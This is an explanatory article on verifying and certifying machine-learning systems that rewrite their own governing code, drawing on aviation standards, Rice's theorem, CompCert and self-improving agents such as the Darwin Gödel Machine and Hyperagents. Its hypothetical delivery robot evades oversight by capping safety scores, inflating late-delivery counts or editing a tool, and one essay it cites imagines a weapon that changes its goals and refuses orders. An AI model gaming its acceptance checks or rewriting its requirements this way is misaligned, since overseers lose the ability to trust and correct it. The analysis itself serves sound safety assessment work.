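# Verifying and testing systems that write the code governing their own weighting of data and tasks

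## What these systems do, and what it means to verify them

A machine-learning system is a program that learns much of its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. Training adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs score well on the examples. Somebody has to decide how much each example counts toward that score and, if the system does several jobs, how much each job counts. People usually decide this before training starts. Some systems keep adjusting these proportions while in use or between versions, and a growing number of research systems write code that changes how they work.

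Anyone deciding whether to trust such a system uses terms from engineering, and engineers developed most of them for objects that do not change.

### Verification, validation, testing, certification

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, an entry in an online handbook of systems engineering, summarizes this as "The system was built right." For example, if a specification requires an electric kettle to switch off within ten seconds of boiling, an engineer could verify the kettle by working through the thermostat's design and then timing some kettles with a stopwatch.

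Validation means showing that the stated requirements are the right ones for the system's use. A kettle may always switch off on time and still have a lid that people with arthritis can't open, which is a serious fault if the makers meant it for elderly customers. Verification won't catch this, because nobody wrote a requirement about the lid.

Testing means running all or part of a system under chosen conditions and observing what happens. The current IEEE standard on verification and validation (IEEE, 2025) also lists analysis, review and inspection as methods. Flight tests of a new aircraft, for example, provide evidence about the speeds and loads that the pilots actually flew. Extending that evidence to other speeds and loads requires an argument, which nearly always assumes that the aircraft stays the same.

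Certification is an authority's formal finding that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in seven phases, which it describes in *How it Works* (2026). The agency and the manufacturer agree early on which rules apply to the design and how the manufacturer will show compliance with each one. Inspections and flight tests come later, and the FAA then issues a type certificate, which approves the design. If the manufacturer later wants to change the design, the agency can amend the certificate. According to the FAA's *Amended Type Certificate*, the amendment covers both the modification and its effect on the original design.

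A certificate goes further than a verification report. Under the international standard for software vocabulary, as quoted by the software vendor Squoring, a certified system must comply with its requirements and also be "acceptable for operational use". Whether it is acceptable is a judgment about a particular system in a particular setting.

### What the weights do

During training, a formula called the loss turns each mistake into a number: the worse the output, the larger the number. Training searches for parameters that make the total small. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdNanny*, write out the total for a language model that labels data and generates search queries behind Microsoft's Bing Ads. In slightly simplified notation it is

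L(θ) = Σₜ λₜ · averageᵢ [ wₜᵢ · ℓₜᵢ(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters and ℓₜᵢ is the loss on example i of task t. The number wₜᵢ is a data weight, which sets how much one example counts. At zero, the example might as well not exist. Double it, and a mistake on that example costs twice as much, so training will give up some accuracy elsewhere to avoid the mistake. The number λₜ is a task weight, and it does the same for a whole task at once. (Researchers often call the parameters of a neural network "weights" too. They are different things, and "parameters" is the safer word for them.)

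AdNanny adjusts both data weights and task weights during training. To set data weights, the training code compares two successive snapshots of the model. It gives less weight to examples on which the model has improved a lot and more to examples on which it is not improving, with a floor and a ceiling on the weights. To set task weights, the code raises each task's shortfall from a perfect score to a power α, then divides by the sum of these values over all tasks. For example, two tasks scoring 0.9 and 0.6 have shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.4, so with α = 1 their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. With α = 2 the weights are roughly 0.06 and 0.94, so the stronger task nearly drops out of training even though the data has not changed.

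The code that does this arithmetic is governing code, which means code that sets data and task weights or decides which changes to the system to keep. People wrote AdNanny's governing code, and it does not change.

Another way to make data count for more is to show it to the model more often. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sampling weights, which control how often each source of data appears, from loss weights, which scale the penalty for the model's mistakes on that source. The two have different ideal values. In linear regression, the simplest case in the paper, the best loss weight for a source is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise in its labels, so a source with twice the variance should get half the weight. The best sampling weight depends instead on how much the training signal varies between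 examples within a source.

An assessor needs a record of the loss weights as well as the training data, including any changes to the weights during training. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reports an experiment in which several language models trained on the same stream of text, and only the relative loss weight on two kinds of data differed. Doubling the weight on one kind improved scores on both a broad test of knowledge and a set of school mathematics problems. A complete record of the training data would have shown no difference between those models.

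### Five degrees of change

Systems differ in how much of this machinery they can alter by themselves. It helps to sort them into five degrees:

1. The system is frozen.
2. A fixed rule adjusts the system's parameters.
3. The system chooses the data or settings that go into a fixed learning rule.
4. The system writes the code that changes it.
5. The system also rewrites the procedure that proposes changes, or the one that judges them.

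*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional approach, from which newer work departs. Developers train a model, freeze it, and expect it to perform reliably from then on. The world around the model may change, but the model that runs is still the one the assessor examined.

Engineers ordinarily use "online learning" to mean a fixed rule that adjusts parameters. One example in the survey is Tent, a method for keeping a classifier accurate when its inputs start to differ from its training data. As new inputs arrive, Tent adjusts the parameters to make the classifier's predictions more confident. This doesn't require correct answers, but it relies on the assumption that confident predictions tend to be right. The assumption can fail. Niu and colleagues cite research in which updates like Tent's helped at first but made accuracy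 worse after running for long enough.

Regulators already have difficulty with this degree of change. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) noted that some aviation safety standards imply that critical software must always give the same output for the same input, and that adaptive flight software does not do this because its parameters change during flight.

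Still, online learning is not self-written code. The parameters change and the program that changes them does not. In the kinds of learning that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts with self-modifying agents, human researchers write the learning algorithm and its code stays put while the agent learns. An assessor can read that code on the first day and know that the same code will be running on the thousandth. (Nor is every program that alters its own instructions relevant here. Programmers have used "self-modifying code" for decades to mean things like just-in-time compilation, where a program generates faster instructions for itself as it runs, by a method that people fixed in advance.)

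Other systems help choose what they learn from. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training data and ordinary fine-tuning on that data updates its parameters. In one experiment, the model also chose settings such as the learning rate and which types of token count in the loss. Choosing which tokens count effectively weights the data, so the system already influences its own weighting, though it can only choose from options that people defined.

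SEAL gives the model a template describing what the training data should look like. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write the template. This did worse in their trial, where the best version answered 45.1% of questions correctly, against 50.3% for the best human-written template. They note that a "self-edit" could in principle be arbitrary code, but they exclude that to keep the study manageable. The learning rule stays fixed and only its inputs vary, so an assessor has a known operation to study, even if the range of possible inputs is enormous.

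When the system writes the code, the operation is no longer known in advance. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a language model examines its own parameters and its right and wrong answers, then writes a program that edits the parameters directly, without a learning rule. The part of a system that proposes new code, here the model, is called the generator. The check that a proposed change must pass before it becomes part of the system is called the acceptance gate. Zhang and Li's gate is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model never reads the problems and cannot alter the gate.

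Their programs edit parameters, but a model that can write those programs can presumably also write one that sets data weights, since both are text. A system that writes or rewrites part of its own governing code is self-modifying.

At the last degree, a system can also change the procedure it uses to improve itself. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the procedure that proposes changes is part of the program the system can edit, so one change can alter how the system comes up with the next. The system cannot change how new versions are scored. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets agents and the evaluators that grade them change together, but part of the design still stays fixed. According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), each evaluator is frozen for a period, and a challenger replaces it only after a comparison against known correct answers that the designers held back. A system's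 fixed core is the part that none of its own changes can alter.

On the published evidence, systems rarely have no fixed core at all. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and mainly distinguished systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator from systems that also change the criteria of improvement and have no fixed outside standard. Nearly all the papers described the first kind. Chen and colleagues add that they could see the practice of the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish, and the most advanced cases are probably there.

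Other classifications use different criteria. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 scheme, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts, has three levels: a system that alters its code without necessarily improving, a system that improves within a fixed framework, and a system that gets better at improving itself. This is a reasonable way to ask how far self-improvement might go, but it is less useful to an assessor, because a change that doesn't improve a system can still make it dangerous. The assessor needs to know who wrote the code that makes the changes, and which parts of that code the system cannot alter.

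### A small example

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two routes, action X and action Y. X scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for safety. Y scores 0.5 for speed and 0.9 for safety. The robot computes a value for each,

value = w × speed + (1 − w) × safety

and takes the action with the higher value. The task weight w sets how much speed counts, and safety gets the rest.

| w | Value of X | Value of Y | Choice |
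|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Y |
| 5/9 (about 0.556) | 0.68 | 0.68 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 | X |

The value of X simplifies to 0.4 + 0.5w and the value of Y to 0.9 − 0.4w, so the two are equal when w = 5/9. The robot takes the safe route when w is below 5/9 and the fast route when it is above.

A tester who runs the robot at w = 0.5 will see it take the safe route and will correctly record a pass, but that result doesn't show which route it will take at w = 0.6. Only w differs between the two settings. The scores are the same, the arithmetic is right, and there is no bug to find.

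If only w can change, the tester can cover a whole range of settings with two tests. The difference between the two values is linear in w, so if Y wins at w = 0 and at w = 0.55, it also wins everywhere in between. A rule that keeps w at or below 0.55 would ensure that this result continues to hold.

Suppose the robot then rewrites the formula, adding a line that treats every safety score above 0.4 as exactly 0.4, perhaps because deliveries got faster in trials when it did. The weight is still 0.5 and X is still worth 0.65, but Y has dropped to 0.45, and X now wins at every w above zero. The tester's range was correct for the old formula, which the robot no longer uses.

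## Why certification before use does not reach code written later

A certificate for the delivery robot would have the same weakness as the tester's range. Once the robot rewrites its formula, the certificate describes a formula the robot no longer uses.

The argument that this can happen to any self-modifying system goes roughly like this:

1. An authority can certify a system before use only if somebody can specify, predict and verify its correct behaviour before use.
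2. A self-modifying system's later behaviour depends on code that it has not yet written.
3. Nobody can verify code that does not exist.
4. So no certificate issued before use can cover the system's later behaviour.

Premise 1 is a fair account of aviation certification. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues write in their 2015 report for NASA, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, that civil aviation certification rests on the idea that correct behaviour must be "completely specified and verified prior to operation". Premise 2 is true more or less by definition, although later behaviour also depends on the fixed core and on any limits it puts on new code. Premise 3 is false, because engineers already have guarantees about code that nobody has written yet, and at least one nuclear safety platform uses one. A weaker version of the premise is true, but it rules out only some self-modifying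 systems.

### The FAA's study of adaptive software

The FAA sponsored a study of a milder case, where the system learns in flight but its code stays the same. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) asked in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* whether such software could meet DO-178B and DO-178C, two versions of the standard that developers normally follow to get aircraft software approved. They worked for Honeywell and NASA, and their report does not set FAA policy.

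Adaptive systems are harder to predict than conventional ones because their behaviour depends on what they have learned. An engineer who knows a conventional controller's configuration and the flight conditions can predict its performance fairly well. For an adaptive controller, the engineer also needs to know its learning history.

Because adaptive systems vary so much, Wilkinson and colleagues analysed a single example, a flight controller that estimates how the aircraft is responding and calculates better values for its own control parameters. It uses the new values only when something triggers the change, such as a command from the pilot or a sign that a part has failed. They then went through the standard's objectives to identify which would be harder to meet for this controller than for an ordinary one.

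The controller's parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many settings, and nobody can test them all. Wilkinson and colleagues add that review and conventional analysis can't show that the controller meets every requirement at every setting either. Ordinary autopilots also have real-valued inputs, such as airspeed, but testers divide those inputs into groups that the software should treat alike, called equivalence classes, and test a few members of each. Nobody knew how to divide the learned settings this way.

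A tester also needs to know the correct output for each test. For an ordinary program, the requirements specify it, such as how far a control surface should move at a given airspeed and stick position. The adaptive controller's output depends on a learned state that, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, the tester cannot observe, so the correct output is hard to determine. They note that their example is deterministic for anyone who knows its full starting conditions, including the learned values. Better logging should therefore help, since a tester with a record of those values could reproduce what the controller did. The tester would still need to determine whether the controller should have learned those values.

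Testers of aircraft software judge when to stop testing by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have exercised. This measure works badly when behaviour depends on learned numbers. The delivery robot's formula is a single line, so one test at w = 0.5 exercises all of it. The tester can then report full coverage without finding out that the robot changes route at w = 0.6. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a measure of how much of the learned state the tests had covered, but no such technique was known.

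They propose relying less on testing and more on mathematical analysis, and limiting the system as a whole. Engineers first make a structured case for what would keep the aircraft safe, then turn it into requirements, and only then verify that the software meets them. For the example controller, parameters must stay within ranges chosen in advance to guarantee stability, and the gap between the actual and desired response must shrink to almost nothing. Other requirements specify when adaptation may begin and what happens if a learned value leaves its range. If engineers write these requirements in mathematical notation, they can use formal methods, which prove statements about a model of the system, to cover every permitted setting at once. The two tests that covered a whole range of w for the delivery robot did this on a tiny scale.

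Wilkinson and colleagues thought this approach would fit within existing regulation without major changes, but they were less sure that it was ready. They had not finished going through the standard's objectives, and some of the tools did not exist. They recommended trying the approach on a real adaptive system.

The remedy does not extend to systems that write code, because Wilkinson and colleagues left those out. They wanted an example that a computer model could represent accurately enough for automated analysis. They excluded genetic algorithms, which breed solutions by random variation and selection, and "reflection", which included self-modifying code, because both "appeared to present extreme modeling difficulty". This was a tentative judgement from early in the work, and they report no failed attempt to model such a system. The study therefore doesn't show that self-modifying code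 is impossible to verify, but its fairly hopeful conclusion doesn't cover such code.

The remedy suits parameters better than code because an engineer who knows the code that uses a number can put a ceiling on that number and reason about everything below it. When the delivery robot added its line about safety scores, w was still 0.5, well inside the permitted range.

Much of the paperwork also assumes fixed code. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008), a NASA engineer listed 25 things developers are expected to do under DO-178B and marked six as harder for adaptive software, including defining the requirements and writing the test cases. Providing the source code was not among the six, which is right for a controller that adjusts its own parameters, because its developer already has the code. But if a system modifies its own code, the developer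 can provide only the first version.

Jacklin also reports some developers' objection that existing methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, even for adaptive software. Jacklin replies that people can certainly produce the documents, but that the standard offers no way to measure whether the plans in them are adequate. The FAA and the engineers who work with it have to judge that, and in 2008 they had no certified adaptive flight controller to compare a new one against.

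### What testing and proof take for granted

Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) write in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* that traditional testing and proving cannot certify online adaptive systems because these methods rely on assumptions that such systems don't meet. Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, list the assumptions behind some of the usual methods. Testing assumes that the test conditions are at least as demanding as the conditions of use. Proof assumes that the program's environment will match the rules used in the proof. Fault tolerance, which means recovering from errors before they cause a failure, assumes that the error detection and recovery code has no faults.

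They write every verification result in one form, which in slightly simplified notation is

P(S satisfies R | A) = p

That is, given the assumptions A, the system S meets the specification R with probability p. A proof aims for p = 1. Testing gives a lower p for the full specification, and even that figure depends on the test data being representative of all the inputs, an assumption Sheldon and Mili call "usually a doubtful proposition".

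Self-modification can affect S, A or R. If the delivery robot rewrites its formula, S is a different program. If it rewrites its error-recovery code, it may break one of the assumptions in A. If it rewrites the code that scores its own performance, and people were using that score as the specification, then R has changed too. In each case, the old result is still true of the old system, but that system is no longer in use.

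A system can also break A just by behaving differently. Suppose testers watched the robot on quiet streets because it chose them. If it later comes to prefer the fast route, that change will bring it into traffic that the tests never included.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues call traditional techniques "practically useless" for online adaptive systems, arguing that nobody can analyse every relevant safety and stability issue beforehand. That seems too strong, given how much Wilkinson and colleagues expected from analysis once engineers had limited the parameters. Sheldon and Mili were also more hopeful. They wanted to combine results from several methods, each with its own assumptions and probability, into an overall conclusion about an adaptive program.

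Another response is to give up premise 1 and do some of the certifying later. *Runtime Certification*, a paper from the research institute SRI, proposes doing part of it while the system is running. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, say that verification has to cover systems as they evolve as well as when they are first deployed. They suggest that a system should work out whether its own changes have weakened its original verification, and perhaps run new tests on itself. They also note that the part that does the re-verifying has to be verified too. If the system can rewrite that part, there is little reason to trust its results.

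### How much a clean test record is worth

Many assessors will have a record of successful trials and not much else, so it helps to know exactly what such a record supports.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system failing 0.1% of the time would manage it less than 5% of the time:

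0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure, or about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, n such trials support a failure rate below 3/n, so showing a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many trials.

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of highway driving. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take about three million hours without an accident, or some 340 years for one car driving day and night. As they point out, collecting that much data would mean putting an unverified system on the road for a long time.

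The trials must also be independent. Sending the delivery robot down the same street 3,000 times in the same weather is closer to one trial than to 3,000. And if the robot learns from each trip, the last trial tests a slightly different robot from the one tested in the first.

When a system changes itself, the new version has its own failure rate, which trials of the old version don't measure. Unless there is an argument that the old results carry over, testing has to start again. At one minute each, a full set of 3,000 trials takes 50 hours, so a system that rewrites itself once a day replaces each version before its trials are finished.

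Combining the test records of successive versions supports a claim only about their average failure rate. If a system has gone through ten versions and each passed 300 trials, the 3,000 trials without a failure support an average failure rate below 0.1%. But the current version has only 300 trials of its own, which support a rate below 1%. The average would also be 0.1% if the first nine versions never failed and the current one failed once in every hundred trials.

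Trials of the old version still count if someone can show that the change preserved what they tested. If the new version gives the same output as the old one for every input, all the results still apply. A weaker proof can also help. If an analyst proves that the two versions differ on at most one input in 10,000, and the mix of inputs stays the same, the change can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.11%. The new bound depends on the proof about the change, which no number of trials of the old version could replace.

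### Learning weapons

Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of war, applied the argument to weapons in February 2016, in an essay that the University of Oxford republished on its politics blog. She knew of no learning weapons in combat at the time. She was concerned that militaries could not adequately test, verify or validate such weapons, because the weapons would keep changing and developing new capacities.

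Roff begins with Gaak, a small robot in a 2002 experiment with learning robots at a science centre in South Yorkshire. Left alone for fifteen minutes, it found its way along a barrier, went through a gap and crossed a car park to the M1 motorway, where a motorist nearly hit it.

The story shows that a learning machine can do things its makers didn't expect, but they may still have been able to rule those things out. A barrier without a gap would presumably have kept Gaak in, whatever it had learned, and its makers could have known that without predicting its behaviour. Wilkinson and colleagues' limits on the whole system have the same appeal, because an engineer can know what they will prevent a controller from doing without knowing what it will learn.

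Roff's argument is stronger about code. She describes HACMS, a project run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which used mathematical models to generate software that attackers could not take over. She worries about a weapon that both learns in the field and perpetually generates and checks its own code. It might change its sub-goals at first and eventually its goals. It might then refuse proper orders, or decide that unjust acts were the quickest way to reach its objective.

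If the weapon changes its goals, it no longer follows the requirements it was approved against, which is a serious objection to approving it in advance. But writing new code does not by itself cause this. According to Roff, the whole purpose of HACMS was to generate code that came with a mathematical assurance. If that can work for resistance to attack, then it is possible to guarantee at least some things about code a machine has yet to write.

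### Rice's theorem

Some people think that mathematics settles the matter the other way, usually because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof starts by supposing that somebody has a perfect checker for one requirement, say that a program never releases the delivery robot's brakes on a hill. We can turn any program P into a new program Q that first runs P in a sealed-off part of the computer, where P can't affect the robot, and then releases the brakes on a hill if P ever finishes. Q breaks the requirement if and only if P finishes, so running the checker on Q would reveal whether P finishes.

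But no method can determine for every program whether it will finish, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. If such a method existed, we could use it to write a program T that reads the text of any program and determines whether that program would finish when given its own text. If the answer is yes, T runs forever, and if the answer is no, T stops. When given its own text, T would therefore finish if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction. The method can't exist, so the perfect brake checker can't exist either. The same construction works for other requirements, with some other behaviour in place of releasing the brakes.

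This rules out a perfect acceptance gate for arbitrary code, one that accepts all programs that meet the requirement and no others. People often think the theorem rules out much more.

For one thing, it is about all programs at once. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program meets a particular requirement, and engineers do this regularly. Nor does it stop a checker from sometimes giving up. A checker that accepts only what it can prove will turn away some perfectly good programs, but it need never accept a bad one. (How such checkers work on proposed changes is a subject of its own.)

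The theorem also says nothing against checking a restricted class of programs. Suppose the delivery robot can rewrite its formula, but only in the form

value = a × speed + b × safety

with a and b positive. If the two routes keep their original scores, the safe route Y wins whenever

0.5a + 0.9b > 0.9a + 0.4b

which simplifies to b > 0.8a. There are infinitely many formulas of this kind, and one line of algebra sorts all of them, including the ones the robot hasn't written yet. A certificate that said "any formula of this form with b greater than 0.8a" would still be good after the robot had rewritten its formula a thousand times, at least for the choice between these two routes. The line about safety scores would not get in, because a formula of this form has no place for it.

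The theorems of Turing and Rice assume unlimited memory, so they do not strictly apply to real computers. A real computer has a finite number of states, and in principle a checker could follow a program until it either stopped or repeated a state. This is little help in practice, because just 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Restricting the code is usually a better way to make checking possible than relying on the computer's finite memory.

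### A guarantee about unwritten code

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a processor can run. Ordinary compilers have bugs, so compiling a correct program can introduce errors. CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C that comes with a proof that this won't happen.

CompCert's *Context and motivations* sets out the central theorem. For every source program S, if the compiler turns S into machine code C without reporting an error, then C behaves in one of the ways that S allows. In practice, this means that safety properties proved for the source code also hold for the compiled code (*Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy, 2009).

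The theorem covers all source programs, including ones that nobody has written yet. When CompCert compiles a new program next year, the guarantee will already apply to the machine code it produces. Premise 3 therefore can't be right as it stands. People have used this kind of guarantee in safety-critical systems. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear safety platform in which one program generates C code and CompCert compiles it.

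The guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, the parts that people have to trust without a proof. The platform's developers also avoid any CompCert extensions that the proof doesn't cover. Researchers who tested compilers on large numbers of artificial programs found that CompCert still has bugs, though they are orders of magnitude rarer than in ordinary compilers.

CompCert also has an easier task than most self-modifying systems. It is a fixed program with a clear standard of correctness: the machine code it produces must do what the source code specifies. If the source code sends the robot down the dangerous route, the machine code will too. A language model asked to make the robot's deliveries faster has no source program to check its code against. It could write a sensible improvement or the line that ignores safety scores, and either would satisfy the request.

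CompCert shows that a guarantee can cover code written later, but not that every system that writes code can have one. The guarantee has to come from something that exists now and will stay in place, such as a proof about the generator, a restriction on what it can write, or a gate it can't alter.

### Where the argument succeeds

The argument against advance certification works if the generator is unrestricted, meaning that it can write any program and nothing fixed stands between that program and use. The argument doesn't need Rice's theorem, because such a generator can write a program that breaks the requirement. Rice's theorem rules out one proposed fix, a gate that stops all the bad programs and no others. A gate that accepts only programs it can prove meet the requirement is still possible, but a system with that gate is no longer unrestricted, because its generator can propose any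 program but only provably acceptable code will run.

A good track record offers a limited alternative to certification. If 2,995 independent rewrites have all turned out well, the rate of bad rewrites is probably below 0.1%. This statistical guarantee covers code that doesn't exist yet, as long as the generator stays the same, the tasks stay similar and somebody can recognise a bad rewrite. But a system that makes 1,000 rewrites with a 0.1% risk each time has a 63% chance of making at least one bad one. And if the system can also rewrite its generator, the track record may come from a generator it no longer uses.

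The argument also applies if the requirements change with the system, and here restricting the generator may not help. If the system can edit the requirements it is checked against, nobody can say today what a pass will mean next month, however good the proofs are. Even a change much smaller than a weapon choosing new goals can cause this problem. With the delivery robot's extra line in place, both routes score 0.4 for safety, so a checker that used these adjusted scores to confirm that the robot never takes the less safe route would find nothing wrong. Checking against the original scores, stored where the robot couldn't change them, would reveal the problem on the first trip.

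## Listing what the system can rewrite

Keeping the original safety scores where the robot can't change them only works if the robot really can't change them. It is easy to protect one file and overlook something that feeds into it. An assessor should therefore start by listing what the system can change, before looking at any test results. Five questions produce most of the list:

1. What can the system write?
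2. Who proposes a change?
3. Who accepts it?
4. What can the proposer see of the acceptance gate?
5. Can anyone undo the change?

Suppose the delivery robot's owners give these answers. The robot can write its route formula and the file that holds w. A language model on board proposes new formulas. A program on the company's server accepts a formula if 100 simulated trips finish faster than before and without an accident. The model receives its average score on those trips but not the streets in them. The server keeps every old formula, and an engineer can restore one within a minute.

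The third answer is probably the most worrying, because 100 trips without an accident are only evidence that the accident rate is below about 3%. The fourth answer matters just as much, because if the model could read the streets in advance, it could write a formula that is safe only on those streets, and the owners would learn very little from the 100 trips.

A person, a program or a model can propose or accept a change. Sometimes one model does both, and it may then miss its own mistakes when checking the code it wrote. Undoing a change also has limits, since restoring the old formula doesn't undo a collision or remove what the robot learned on trips under the new one.

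### Changes by an indirect route

Suppose the owners lock both the formula and the file that holds w. Fixed code now sets w each night to the share of the last 100 deliveries that arrived late, and the robot keeps the delivery log. With 50 late deliveries, w is 0.5 and the robot takes the safe route. With 56, w is 0.56, just above the 5/9 at which the two routes tie, and the robot takes the fast route. The robot could raise the count to 56 by promising customers earlier arrival times, which would change the weight without changing the governing code.

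The robot can also change its choices by editing a tool that its formula uses. If the formula gets its safety scores from a mapping tool that the robot can edit, the robot can make the tool return 0.4 for both routes. That has the same effect on the choice as the line it once added to its formula, but an engineer comparing the old and new formulas would find no difference.

A component counts as writable if the system can change the component's behavior, even if it can't edit the component's code. To find these components, the assessor can start with each number that governs the system and list everything that goes into computing it. The assessor then does the same for each item on the list, stopping at anything the system can't affect.

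If this is followed strictly, almost everything counts as writable, because the robot can affect its log just by driving slowly. The list should therefore also record how far each change can go. If the fixed code never sets w above 0.55, no number of late deliveries will move the robot to the fast route, so the assessor doesn't need to worry about the log for this choice.

A component's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay frozen. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to the architecture, training objective or optimization of other language models. They estimated that training a model to test every proposal would have cost over $16 million, so they used a second language model to predict how much each proposal would help, and the first model learned from those predictions. The second model's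 parameters never change, but it bases its predictions on a file of past results, to which the researchers keep adding results from real tests of the first model's most promising proposals.

They changed the file because, when they left it alone, the predictions eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. But changing it lets the model in training influence what its own judge reads, so the judge belongs on the list of things the system can rewrite. This influence is limited, because the model affects which proposals get a real test but not the test results.

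### Agents that edit their own programs

Most of the self-improving systems here leave the language model unchanged and change the program around it, which researchers call the harness. The harness includes the prompts, the tools the model can call and the code that determines what happens next. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a coding agent that rewrites its own harness in Python while the model stays frozen.

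Each round begins when a fixed program picks an earlier version of the agent as a parent. A model then reads the log of a task the parent attempted and suggests one improvement. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, and the copy attempts a set of coding tasks. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of versions that may become parents later, even if it scored low on the tasks.

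After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. It had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a task and using a model to pick the best.

The step that suggests improvements is given much of the gate. Zhang and colleagues reproduce its prompt in their later paper on Hyperagents, and for SWE-bench it includes the private tests that decide whether a solution is correct, along with the results. The agent doesn't see these tests while it is solving a task. The prompt also includes an instruction to suggest general improvements rather than fixes for one problem, but nothing enforces it.

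Some evidence suggests that the agent's improvement carried over to tasks it did not evolve on. The version that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. But a version that evolved on Polyglot scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided its evolution and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The 50% figure for SWE-bench also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it may be somewhat inflated.

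In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that suggests improvements, and the agent can't edit it. Hyperagents can edit that step too, and it starts out as little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The scoring stays fixed, and so do the task data, the language model, the number of rounds and (in the main experiments) the method of choosing parents.

Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding and much better on other tasks. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored 0 because it failed to give answers in the required format, so a better comparison is the 63% scored by an existing AI reviewer that people had designed.

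For an assessor, the more important result is about where the improvement was. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and set them to produce graders for olympiad mathematics. They held the proposing part fixed for this test. After 50 rounds, the best graders typically reached 63% accuracy. Transferring only the part that proposes changes gave 62%, and transferring only the part that does tasks gave 10%. The generator itself had become much better at producing changes, so an assessor who had studied it on the first day would have known little about the one that was running later. (Among other things, it had written itself a record of past scores and a file of notes, which later versions read before making changes.)

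In one task, the agent had to write governing code for a different learner, in the form of reward functions that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training and so determine how much each objective counts. On a new task, making the robot raise its body as high as possible, the agent's reward functions scored 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a reward that simply measured height. The agent's functions usually taught the robot to jump, while those written by agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customized for the task often taught it only to stand tall.

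The choice of parents shows how a fixed rule can have writable inputs. The chance that a version becomes a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − m))) × 1 / (1 + c)

where s is its score, m is the average of the three best scores and c is its number of working children. Suppose m is 0.5. A version that scores 0.7 and has nine working children gets 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.088. A version that scores 0.3 and has none gets 0.12, so the worse version is the likelier parent. This is deliberate, since a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one. But broken children don't count toward c, so a version that produced nothing else would keep its full chance of selection. The agents can't edit the rule, but they can affect both numbers that go into it.

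### Keeping the graders out of reach

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that one person built to work on open problems whose answers a program can check. Its agents can rewrite the genome, which contains prompts, tools, notes and the procedure for proposing changes. They can't write to the kernel, which contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the acceptance gate, the spending limits and the version history. Anything that would let an agent change its own grade goes in the kernel, which is a sensible rule.

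A language model proposes each change to the genome. The gate first checks that the change touches only genome files, and at most twelve of them. It then runs the new version on two sets of tasks and rejects it if its score on either set falls by more than 0.03 or it costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the gate holds the change for a person to review, presumably because a gain that large is more likely to be a mistake or a trick than real progress.

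In six days, the system found four results beyond the published records on open problems in quantum information. All four came from the original genome, without any self-improvement. Only one change that the system derived for itself reached the gate. It raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but the gate rejected it because it doubled the cost. The gate followed its rules, but a single decision is little evidence of its reliability.

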